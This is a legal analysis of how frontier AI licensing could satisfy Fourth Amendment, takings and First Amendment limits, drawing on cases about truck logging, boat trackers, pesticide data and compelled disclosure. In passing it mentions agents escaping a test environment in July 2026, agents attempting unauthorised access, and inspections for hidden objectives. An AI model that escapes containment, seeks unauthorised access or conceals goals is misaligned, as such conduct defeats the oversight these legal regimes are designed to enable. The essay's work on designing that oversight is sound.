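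In 2012 Congress removed most of the doubt about authority by directing the Department of Transportation to require electronic logging devices in most interstate trucks. The devices connect to the engine and automatically record whether it is running, the time and the vehicle's approximate location. Congress also told the department to consider drivers' privacy and guard against harassment. The department issued the rule in 2015, and the drivers' association sued again.

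This time the association lost on every point in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), in an opinion written by Judge Hamilton. On the statute, the drivers argued that the devices were not truly automatic, because drivers still entered some information by hand, and that the department had defined harassment too narrowly. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Denies Challenge to FMCSA Electronic Logging Device Rule* (2016) reported that the court found the rule close enough to what Congress had ordered.

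Hamilton held that trucking was closely regulated and that the scheme passed the *Burger* test under the Fourth Amendment. The court did not need to decide whether installing the device was a search, because officials' later inspection of the data was reasonable anyway. The inspection was also narrow, since the device recorded a few facts about driving time. The carrier kept this record, with no requirement to send the government a live feed, and officials looked at it when they checked compliance.

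The first ruling changed the monitoring rule that truckers later failed to overturn. Congress and the agency had to decide who else could use the records and for what. An AI logging law would need similar limits, because records collected for safety would also be useful to other agencies and to the developer.

### Trackers on fishing boats

Charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico take small groups out for fishing or sightseeing. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service required their owners to install equipment that sent the boats' positions to the government at least once an hour, every day of the year, with limited exceptions such as time in port. The rule applied even when owners used their boats for pleasure. The equipment cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, for businesses with a net income of roughly $26,000 a year.

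In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Elrod (2023), writing for the Fifth Circuit, set aside the tracking rule. The fisheries statute let the agency require equipment that helped enforce the statute. But the statute called for data such as catch, gear, and the time and place of fishing, and a tracker showed only where the boat was. Captains already had to declare each trip and report their catch, and the government's lawyer could not name one documented case of false trip reporting.

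The agency also relied on a general power to adopt "necessary and appropriate" measures. Elrod concluded that the expected benefits were not reasonably related to the costs, including the loss of privacy. The court separately found that the agency had acted arbitrarily. Several people had objected during the consultation that tracking violated their Fourth Amendment rights, but the agency had answered as if they were worried only about confidential business data.

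The constitutional part of the opinion has limited authority. Two of the three judges concluded that charter fishing was not closely regulated, but Chief Judge Richman did not join that part. The two judges said the lower court had been wrong to consider fishing in general. Charter boats accounted for about 0.2% of annual fishing in the Gulf, and the government had shown no history of searching them without a warrant. Elrod had serious doubts about the tracking but expressly left the Fourth Amendment question undecided. NOAA Fisheries confirmed that the ruling ended the Gulf reporting programme and did not affect the one in the South Atlantic.

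An agency in the same position today would have even less room to read a statute broadly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute about whether herring boats had to pay for onboard observers, the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws.

The most important ruling for continuous monitoring concerns Maine's lobster boats. Since December 2023 the state has required lobstermen with federal permits to have a tracker on board whenever their boat is in the water. The tracker reports the boat's position every minute at sea and every six hours at the dock, according to Courthouse News. It can also record audio, though Maine denies using that feature. The state wanted the data to protect endangered right whales from fishing lines, estimate lobster stocks and enforce fishing rules offshore.

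Frank Thompson and four other lobstermen sued under the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge dismissed the case but thought it raised serious issues and encouraged them to appeal. In November 2025 the First Circuit upheld the tracking rule.

The court's reading of the *Burger* test favours regulators. Thompson argued that Maine did not need his boat's position every minute, or at all when it was not fishing for lobster. The court answered that the necessity condition concerns whether the government needs to search *without a warrant*. If it does, the method of searching need only reasonably serve its purpose. Thompson's alternatives, such as less frequent signals, would still have been less intrusive searches without a warrant.

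On the third condition, the court accepted that tracking is a constant search, which is in tension with the time limits imposed in earlier cases. But tracking gives officials no discretion over whom to search or when. It applies equally to every permit holder, and the device transmits only time and position. Truck inspections limited to office hours would fail because trucks run at night, and the court thought lobster boats likewise had to be tracked while in the water.

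Concessions by both sides limit the ruling. Maine accepted that the tracking was a search. The lobstermen accepted in the trial court that their industry was closely regulated, and the First Circuit did not let them withdraw that concession on appeal. The court therefore never decided whether lobster fishing belongs in that category, or whether *Patel* had changed the standard.

Thompson took the case to the Supreme Court. Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues (2026) argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the state was trespassing on Thompson's boat and making surveillance a condition of keeping a fishing licence. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Maine stressed the concessions and pointed out that the device transmits only position. On 5 October 2026, the Court refused to hear the case, leaving about 1,200 Maine fishermen subject to tracking, as ABC News reported in *Supreme Court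 declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the First Circuit.

Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warned that the ruling gives any agency a template for constantly tracking a closely regulated industry, with no court involved and no end date. That seems a fair reading of the necessity holding. If a court asks only whether the agency needs to act without a warrant, the second condition does little to stop the agency from collecting more than it needs. Protection against excess collection then depends mostly on the third condition, which the tracking in Thompson's case easily met because the data was so limited.

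### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

To decide whether an industry is closely regulated, the Fifth Circuit considers the history of warrantless searches in the industry, how extensive the regulation is, whether other states regulate it in similar ways, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated. The last factor supports treating frontier AI as closely regulated, but the first three weigh against it.

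There is no history of warrantless searches of AI developers. A regulator could follow Blackmun and call frontier AI a new branch of an older trade, but it is hard to say which trade. Software companies have never been subject to routine inspection. The remark about nuclear power in *Dewey* helps somewhat, since it shows that a dangerous industry need not be old to count as closely regulated. But the Court was discussing an industry that was already regulated, even if only recently. Nuclear plants had needed federal licences since the 1950s, while most AI regulation so far consists of duties to publish and report.

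California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, whereas nearly forty states joined New York in inspecting junkyards. None of the three AI laws provides for warrantless inspections of a company. Illinois's annual audits are a step toward inspection, but a developer that expects an auditor would not necessarily expect the police or a government official.

The argument from danger is much stronger. The disasters that New York's law is meant to prevent are far more serious than stolen car parts. A developer would cite a footnote in *Patel*, where Sotomayor wrote that criminals can put almost any commercial premises to bad use but that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous". Most people likewise use AI for harmless tasks. The regulator's best reply is that some of the risk does not depend on a criminal customer, because it comes from the model's own capabilities and conduct, as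 when agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

Much depends on how a court defines the industry. Elrod insisted on a narrow definition, which would stop a regulator from including every company that uses AI. That could help a frontier licensing law, because the few companies training the largest models are easier to call dangerous and distinctive than the AI industry as a whole. But a narrow definition would also make it harder to extend the same inspections to small agent operators.

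A licensing statute might be enough by itself to make the industry closely regulated. In *Burger*, the Court relied heavily on the same junkyard statute that authorised the inspection, because it also covered licensing, fees, records and penalties. In *Patel*, by contrast, Sotomayor remarked that the city had been wise not to argue that its hotel ordinance made hotels closely regulated. A detailed licensing regime would be much closer to the junkyard statute than to a provision that only authorises inspections. Critics would object that the argument is circular, since the government could reduce a company's constitutional protection just by regulating it more.

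A court deciding in December 2026 whether frontier AI is a closely regulated business should probably hold that it is not. That could change once a licensing statute with regular inspections had applied to a small group of companies for several years. But a legislature would be taking a serious risk if it wrote the first such statute assuming that courts would immediately treat those companies as closely regulated.

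### The Burger conditions applied to a developer

If a court did accept it, the first condition would be easy to meet, because preventing mass casualties or attacks on infrastructure is at least as substantial an interest as preventing car theft or protecting lobster stocks.

Whether the regulator could meet the second condition would depend on what it wanted to inspect. It would struggle to show that it could not wait for a subpoena or a warrant to obtain stored logs, because a licence can require the developer to preserve them. *Patel* also rejected the argument that a company might falsify its records if it had time to object. Surprise would matter more for an inspection of a running system, because a developer could strengthen its safeguards before a visit and relax them afterwards, but a warrant issued without notice to the company would usually preserve the surprise.

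A continuous feed is a better candidate. No judge could approve each transmission in advance, and a company that chose when to report could leave out the worst moments. The First Circuit accepted a similar argument about lobstermen switching their trackers on and off. If other courts follow its reading, the regulator would not have to show that a less detailed feed would be inadequate.

The third condition would limit the contents of that feed. An automatic feed on the same terms for every licence holder would leave officials little discretion over whom to search. But the First Circuit also relied on the tracker not recording everything that happened on the boat. A complete copy of users' conversations would come close to recording everything that happens at an AI company, and it would raise a separate concern about the users' own privacy. Counts of refused requests, safeguard failures and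 agents' attempts to gain unauthorised access would be much easier to defend. The regulator would also need rules on who could search the data after it arrived, because officials would otherwise regain discretion at that stage.

On-site inspections would need their own limits. A statute could set the number of visits each year and specify which systems and records inspectors may examine. A power to enter any data centre whenever an official thought it useful would have the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance.

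### Building review into the licence

A legislature can avoid most of this uncertainty by giving developers the precompliance review that hotels won. The law would require developers to keep specified logs for a fixed period. The regulator would request particular records in writing, and the developer would have perhaps ten days to comply or to object before an administrative judge. A developer that objected would have to preserve the records but would face no penalty until the judge ruled.

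The judge's task would be fairly limited. Under *See*, an agency's demand for business records must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and specific enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome. A request for one model's logs from the week of a reported incident should meet that standard, though a request for everything the company holds probably would not. Objections about trade secrets raise separate questions of property law.

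The regulator would also have to give a developer the chance to ask a judge for review before suspending its licence. *Patel* concerned a criminal penalty, but the Court spoke of penalties in general, and a developer might fear losing its licence far more than a $1,000 fine. A statute should therefore allow suspension when a developer ignores a demand that a judge has upheld or that the developer never contested, but it could not safely allow suspension for asking for the review.

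This would delay the regulator. Sotomayor expected hotels to object only rarely, but a frontier developer is more likely to object because it has lawyers on staff and more to hide or protect. Short deadlines would reduce the delay, as would requiring the developer to hand over uncontested records at once. The statute could allow warrants without notice in urgent cases, and the existing emergency exception would still apply when an AI agent was actively causing harm.

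This procedure is harder to apply to continuous feeds, since review before every transmission is impossible. One solution is to let developers contest the feed's specification before it first takes effect, and again whenever the regulator adds a new kind of data. No court has decided whether reviewing only the specification would be enough outside a closely regulated industry. A safer design would follow the truck rule and leave the detailed logs with the developer until the regulator asks for them. Chicago adopted a similar rule for food trucks, which had to carry GPS devices whose data stayed with private service providers. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld that rule in *LMP Services v. City of Chicago* (2019).

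The statute should also expressly authorise the monitoring. The truckers' victory in 2011 and the charter captains' in 2023 show how easily a vague mandate can fail. The open-ended disclosure statement in New York's law would be a weak basis for ordering a permanent data feed. A clear law would specify which logs to collect, state their purpose and restrict other uses. Regulators making rules under it would still have to respond seriously to privacy objections, because the charter-boat agency lost partly for failing to do so.

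### Inspections of business premises in Europe

European courts ask whether each inspection had a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, and whether safeguards kept it proportionate. They have no special category for closely regulated industries. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for the home can cover company premises. French competition officials had raided 56 companies and taken thousands of documents without a judge's permission, and the Court found that this violated the right.

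A prior warrant is not always necessary. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the company had neither a prior warrant nor effective judicial review afterwards. In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the European Commission may inspect companies in competition cases without a judge's prior approval, since EU courts can review the inspection later. But it annulled two of the inspection decisions because the Commission had told its officials about a separate complaint before the first search, which tempted them to look for evidence outside their mandate.

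European law therefore permits later review than *Patel* usually would, and puts more weight on what officials do with the material. For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act mostly avoids the problem of entering premises, because the Commission asks the provider for documents or access to the model and can fine a provider that refuses.

*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) is the closest European case to a demand for an AI company's logs. Norwegian tax officials wanted a copy of an entire server that several companies shared, including data that had nothing to do with tax. The companies objected, and the officials put the backup tape in a sealed envelope until the complaint was decided. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the demand by five votes to two, largely because of such safeguards. An AI regulator that feared losing evidence could likewise take a sealed copy of the disputed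 logs immediately and open it only after a judge had ruled.

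## What a permit may not demand: property, trade secrets and speech

A regulator could give a developer a hearing before every inspection, satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and still demand something that other parts of the Constitution protect. Developers own valuable trade secrets, and both they and their users have a right to free speech. The regulator can reply that nobody has to apply for a licence.

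American judges once accepted that if a government could refuse a benefit altogether, it could also grant it on any terms it liked. In *McAuliffe v. New Bedford* (1892), a policeman sued after losing his job over political activity. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, answered that the man might have a constitutional right to talk politics but had no constitutional right to be a policeman.

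The U.S. Supreme Court has since rejected that view as a general rule. An unconstitutional condition is a demand that someone give up a constitutional right in return for a government benefit, where the law forbids that trade. In an early case, *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), a trucking firm carried citrus fruit under a private contract. California would let it use the public roads only if it accepted regulation as a common carrier, which serves the general public. The Court struck down the condition, reasoning that if a state could make people give up one constitutional right this way, it could do the same with all the others.

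A company that cannot sell its main product without a licence will give up a great deal to get one, including things the state could not take by direct order. Courts therefore look at what the state is asking for and why, even when the applicant could have gone without the licence. The firm in *Frost* could have stayed off the roads, just as an AI developer could choose not to release its model.

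The doctrine applies only to conditions that affect a protected right. Requiring a developer to keep a working off switch, for example, costs the developer money but does not take a trade secret or compel a statement. Some conditions that do affect a right are still allowed, and the test depends on which right is affected.

### Nexus and proportionality in building permits

The most developed tests come from disputes over building permits. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In one dispute, the Nollans wanted to replace a bungalow on the California coast with a larger house, and the state's Coastal Commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their strip of beach. The commission was concerned that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road.

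In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), Justice Scalia found no "essential nexus" between the harm, a lost view of the beach from the road, and the commission's demand for a public right to walk along the beach, which would not help people on the road see it. The commission could have required a public viewing spot on the property, because that would have served the same purpose as refusing the permit.

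Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge a plumbing supply shop in Tigard, Oregon, and pave its car park. The city asked for about a tenth of the land, partly for a public greenway along a creek and partly for a cycle path. Both demands had a nexus with the project, since paving increases flooding and a bigger shop attracts traffic. But in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court also required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the project's likely impact. The city had found only that a cycle path *could* offset some of the extra traffic, and never explained why a greenway had to be public to prevent floods. It needed to make a finding about this particular project, though not with exact figures.

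Two later cases closed off ways around these tests. A Florida water district refused Coy Koontz permission to build on wetland after he declined to shrink the project or pay for work on the district's own land miles away. The district argued that it had taken nothing, because Koontz had refused its terms. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held that the tests apply even when the applicant refuses the demand, and that they cover demands for money. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could challenge a licence condition without first accepting it.

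George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a prefabricated home on his land in El Dorado County, California. The county had set the fee by legislation, in a general schedule, and California's courts had exempted legislated conditions from the tests. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that exemption in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), so a legislature cannot avoid the tests by writing a condition into a statute. The Court left open whether a condition on a whole class needs findings as specific as those for a condition on one applicant. Frontier AI would have so few licence holders that the regulator could probably make individual findings, and it would be wise to do so.

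### Whether permission to sell is a benefit

All these cases concern land, and courts disagree about how far the tests extend beyond it. The answer depends partly on whether permission to sell a product is a benefit that the government can trade for something else.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme, meant to support raisin prices, that required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the department fined them the value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. The government argued that the Hornes had chosen to enter the raisin market and could have sold their grapes for wine instead. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit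 that the government may "hold hostage".

Roberts had to distinguish an earlier case in which the Court had allowed the government to demand trade secrets from pesticide makers. He reasoned that a licence to sell dangerous chemicals was a valuable benefit, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack". On that reasoning, a legislature that could show that frontier models might help to cause mass casualties would have a good argument that its licence resembled the pesticide registration. The argument would be much weaker for an ordinary chatbot, which is one more reason to keep the licensed class small.

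The Court came closest to approving monitoring conditions in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organisers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a taking, because the state had appropriated the owners' right to keep people out, even though the visits were temporary. But it also held that the government may require access as a condition of certain benefits, and that health and safety inspections will therefore generally not be takings.

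Even under that exception, OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* noted, the condition needs an essential nexus and rough proportionality. The Court thought that ordinary safety inspections would easily meet both requirements. Justice Breyer, dissenting, was less confident, and the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog recounts his list of inspection schemes that the new rule might endanger, from food examination to preschool licensing. The exception also does not settle what counts as a benefit. A state could try to turn any trade into a "benefit" by banning it without a licence, but *Horne* suggests that the Court would not allow this.

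### Pesticide data and cigarette recipes

For AI developers, secrets matter more than access to buildings. Two cases point in different directions on whether the government can demand them.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety studies that it submitted to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Federal law let the agency use the studies to judge rivals' applications and publish some of the results. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Whether the agency had taken them depended on the date:

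| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | A taking if the agency broke the promise |
| After September 1978 | Use and publication on stated terms | No taking |

A company that submitted data after 1978 knew what would happen to it. The Court thought that giving up some secrecy in exchange for a registration was hardly a taking, as long as the condition was rationally related to a legitimate government interest. That test is easier to satisfy than the nexus and rough proportionality tests. The 1978 law also limited what the agency could publish, opening up safety results but generally protecting manufacturing processes.

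The tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, which the First Circuit decided in their favour in December 2002. Massachusetts had required them to list every ingredient of each brand in order of relative amount, and had allowed officials to publish the lists whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health". According to the lead opinion, the companies disclosed such lists only with some guarantee of confidentiality, if at all.

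Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarises the court's reasoning. Protecting public health may have been a compelling purpose, but Massachusetts had not tailored the law to it, and the gains were speculative while the companies' loss of their trade secrets would be enormous. The state had also given the companies no substantial benefit in return. It could not require them to give up their secrets as a condition of selling a lawful product.

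The three judges disagreed in their reasoning. Holland & Knight (2004) explained that Judge Torruella's lead opinion and Judge Lipez's dissent applied the same three-part test, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), but reached opposite results. Under that test, courts weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. In *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, Judge Selya agreed that the law was a taking and an unconstitutional condition, but doubted Torruella's analysis. This split weakens the precedential value of the ruling, which binds only federal courts in the First Circuit.

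Government review and approval explain the difference between the two cases better than danger does, because cigarettes are at least as dangerous as pesticides. The EPA reviewed each pesticide and gave Monsanto a registration, whereas Massachusetts reviewed nothing and attached a disclosure rule to selling cigarettes. A deployment licence under which officials examine and approve a model would be more like Monsanto's bargain. A filing such as the one New York requires would be more like the cigarette law if the state used it to extract secrets for publication.

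The remedies also differed, since Monsanto could sue only for money while the tobacco companies got an injunction. The Supreme Court has since indicated, in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), that courts should generally not block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation. But a state regulator that leaked the weights of a leading model could owe a great deal in compensation, because the weights might be worth billions of dollars.

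### An example: inspecting model weights

Suppose a statute required each licence holder to let two accredited evaluators examine its model's weights for ten working days a year. The evaluators would work on the developer's machines and could not copy the weights. They would retrain the model to remove its safeguards, then test how much it could help someone who stole it make a biological weapon. They would also look inside the model for signs of hidden objectives.

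The nexus is good because the state could refuse a licence if a model is too dangerous to release, and these tests measure that danger. The nexus would disappear if the state used the same visits to check the model for copyrighted material or political bias, as neither would be a reason to refuse a safety licence. The statute should therefore name the risks that evaluators may investigate and bar them from reporting on anything else except evidence of serious crime.

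Proportionality is harder to show, because evaluators can learn a lot by sending a model ordinary queries. *Dolan* suggests that the regulator should identify what queries cannot reveal. An evaluator cannot easily learn from queries alone how a model would behave with its safeguards removed, which matters if someone might steal the model. The regulator would find it harder to justify access to the weights of a smaller model that had shown no dangerous capabilities in repeated tests.

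The inspection also gives more people access to the weights, which raises the risk of a leak, and a leak could cause the harm the licence exists to prevent. This risk counts against letting the regulator keep a copy. A permanent copy would also look more like the taking of the raisins in *Horne* than like an inspection, even though the developer would keep the original.

Whether monitoring infringes trade secrets depends mostly on confidentiality. A secret normally stays protected when it is shown to someone who must keep it, so a temporary inspection under strict rules takes away little of the weights' value. But under *Monsanto*, courts will protect a developer's expectation that the state will keep a statutory promise of secrecy, and the state would have to pay if it broke the promise. The promise must bind the evaluators personally, especially those who also work for a competitor. The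 EU AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets when it demands access to a model or its source code.

On these terms the condition would probably survive a legal challenge. Trade-secret law is still a greater threat to evaluation access than to the other two monitoring conditions, because evaluators need to see what a developer most wants to keep secret. Logs of safeguard failures reveal much less about how a company built its model, and an off switch reveals almost nothing.

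### Whether code, weights and outputs are speech

A licence also decides whether a company may release a model that produces text, so developers may argue that it restricts speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers this argument separately for a model's algorithms, weights and outputs.

They thought the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms. Engineers write training code in languages other people can read, such as Python, and discuss it much as researchers discuss a paper. The algorithms might receive less protection in a commercial setting than in a university.

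Nobody uses a model's billions of weights to communicate an idea, and hardly anyone can interpret them. Mark and Scher therefore compared weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and concluded that the First Amendment probably does not protect them.

For support, Mark and Scher cited the Ninth Circuit's 1999 decision in favour of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The judges ruled on source code and expressed no opinion on object code, but Mark and Scher read the decision as refusing to protect object code. The court also later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. The comparison with object code is still sensible, but it has less authority behind it than they suggest.

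Even if weights are not speech, the First Amendment could still limit how the government regulates them. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper, which are not speech either, because it singled out the press. A developer could argue that weights deserve similar protection because people use its model to write, as the press uses ink and paper.

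Mark and Scher expected courts to protect text that people produce with a model, as an amplified form of the user's own speech. Readers also have an interest in that text, since the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. Mark and Scher thought courts were unlikely to treat the model itself as a speaker with rights. The Supreme Court has extended free speech rights to corporations, but it did so because corporations are associations of people.

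The speech argument is weakest for agents. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for the sellers of a program that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow the signals automatically, so the program worked more like a machine than advice. An agent that moves money or changes files without anyone reading its output seems even further from speech. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or model output is speech, and Mark and Scher sensibly advised legislators to assume strong protection.

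### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

If model outputs are speech, a rule against releasing a model without permission could be a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

Mark and Scher distinguished an outright ban on publication from a licensing scheme. A ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

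Licensing is an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if it has procedural safeguards. These come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme put the burden on the exhibitor and could delay a film for a long time. A censorship scheme would have to meet these requirements:

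1. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is protected.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the status quo.
3. The exhibitor must be able to get a prompt final decision from a judge.

Mark and Scher added a requirement from other cases, that the law give officials clear standards for approving or refusing. They also said that the government must justify a refusal, but the Court has since relaxed that part for business licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned sexually oriented businesses, three justices said that the city did not have to go to court because the applicants had a strong incentive to challenge a refusal. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court accepted ordinary judicial review where the licensing criteria were neutral. Frontier developers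 can afford to seek such review.

Delay would be the main weakness of an AI licence. *Freedman* did not set a number of days, but in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) the Court read time limits into the law on importing obscene material, giving customs officials 14 days to start a court case and judges 60 more to decide it. The 90-day review in the Senate bill of 2024 would not have been a restraint, because developers could have released their models in the meantime. Under a true licence, a review of that length could well be a restraint, especially if the regulator could extend it.

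*Freedman* does not apply to a scheme that is content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for park events of more than fifty people because it applied to picnics and protests alike. An AI safety test might qualify if it checked whether a model tries to escape its test environment. A test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon is harder to call neutral, because the evaluator has to read the text.

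Mark and Scher acknowledged that courts could treat safety tests as either content-neutral or content-based rules. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonable fit. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. This precedent would help a regulator whose evidence about AI consisted of test results and forecasts.

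Prior-restraint doctrine threatens the shutdown-capability condition more than any other monitoring condition, because using a shutdown switch could silence millions of people at once, even though keeping one restricts nobody's speech. The closest precedent, *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), favours the government. The Court upheld a law that would close an app with more than 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted Congress's concern about data collection. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) also helps the government, because it allowed New York to close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, on the ground that the closure responded to conduct and not to books. A regulator could make the same argument for stopping an agent because it was breaking into computers, but not for stopping a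 chatbot because of its political answers.

Open release is a harder case because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies. A rule that every licensed model must have a working off switch would therefore, in practice, ban publishing weights. Researchers who publish weights to share their work could call this ban a prior restraint on publication. A legislature could exempt models below a capability threshold. That would leave most academic publishing alone, and the government would have to defend the ban only where the danger was greatest.

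### Reports that a licence can compel

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. A licence that requires reports is subject to this limit, although courts are much more tolerant when the reports state simple facts about a business.

In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the lawyer's own services. Such a rule must be reasonably related to a state interest, such as preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

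*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limit of this tolerance. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Unlicensed clinics had to announce that they were unlicensed. The Court held that both rules were probably unconstitutional, the first because the notice concerned the state's services and a controversial subject, and the second because it was too burdensome and California had not shown that the harm it addressed existed. The Court also warned that a state cannot reduce a group's right to free speech just by imposing a licensing requirement, and a developer would certainly cite that warning.

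In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to technology companies. California had required large social media platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the assessments would have gone to the state and not to the public.

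The most useful recent guidance comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate case that the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. California required large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and energy use, and later those of their suppliers and customers. A separate law required reports on their financial risks from climate change. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court treated the reports on a company's own emissions as commercial speech, comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets", and upheld that requirement for now under intermediate scrutiny.

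The other reports probably failed strict scrutiny. The reports on suppliers and customers covered conduct that the company did not control. In the climate-risk reports, companies had to predict things like future legislation and reputational harm, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reported that the court saw these predictions as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. The decision was divided and preliminary, and the full court or the Supreme Court could still review it.

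Under these cases, requiring an AI company to report a count of safeguard failures is much safer from legal challenge than requiring an essay on catastrophic risk, because the count is a fact about the company's own operations. A prediction of how likely the model is to cause a disaster is closer to a climate-risk report, though a judge might find AI safety less politically contested. Some laws already require such assessments, including New York's, which requires summaries of internal risk.

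In *Sanchez*, the court credited studies that linked mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions to reductions of about 7% to 8%, and faulted California for having no comparable evidence about suppliers' emissions. A legislature that wanted continuous logs would likewise need at least some evidence that the logs help someone catch dangerous behaviour.

Compelled-speech law threatens logging more than any other permit condition, especially if the logs include what users typed. The best precedent for users is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to name their major donors to the state when they renewed their registration. About 60,000 charities renewed each year, but the state had used the lists in only five of 540 investigations over a decade, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential ones online. The Supreme Court struck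 the rule down because it could deter people from associating with a cause, and because the state could have asked for the names when it needed them. A regulator that collected everyone's conversations in case they later proved useful would make the same mistake on a far larger scale.

Keeping reports confidential helps protect trade secrets but may make the requirement harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. The Ninth Circuit upheld the emissions reports because they inform investors, and a confidential feed to a regulator doesn't inform buyers or investors. The government would instead have to argue that handing over existing records, as companies do with tax and safety records, is part of ordinary regulation and not speech. That argument is strong for automatic telemetry but weak for a document the developer has to write.

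### xAI's challenge in California

Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is already testing these arguments in court. It sued over California's AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. The law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size and whether they contain personal information.

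Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He was tempted to use *Zauderer* but thought the Supreme Court had mostly confined it to misleading advertisements, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood. He also thought the law was probably clear enough, since a precise list of topics follows the vague phrase "high-level summary".

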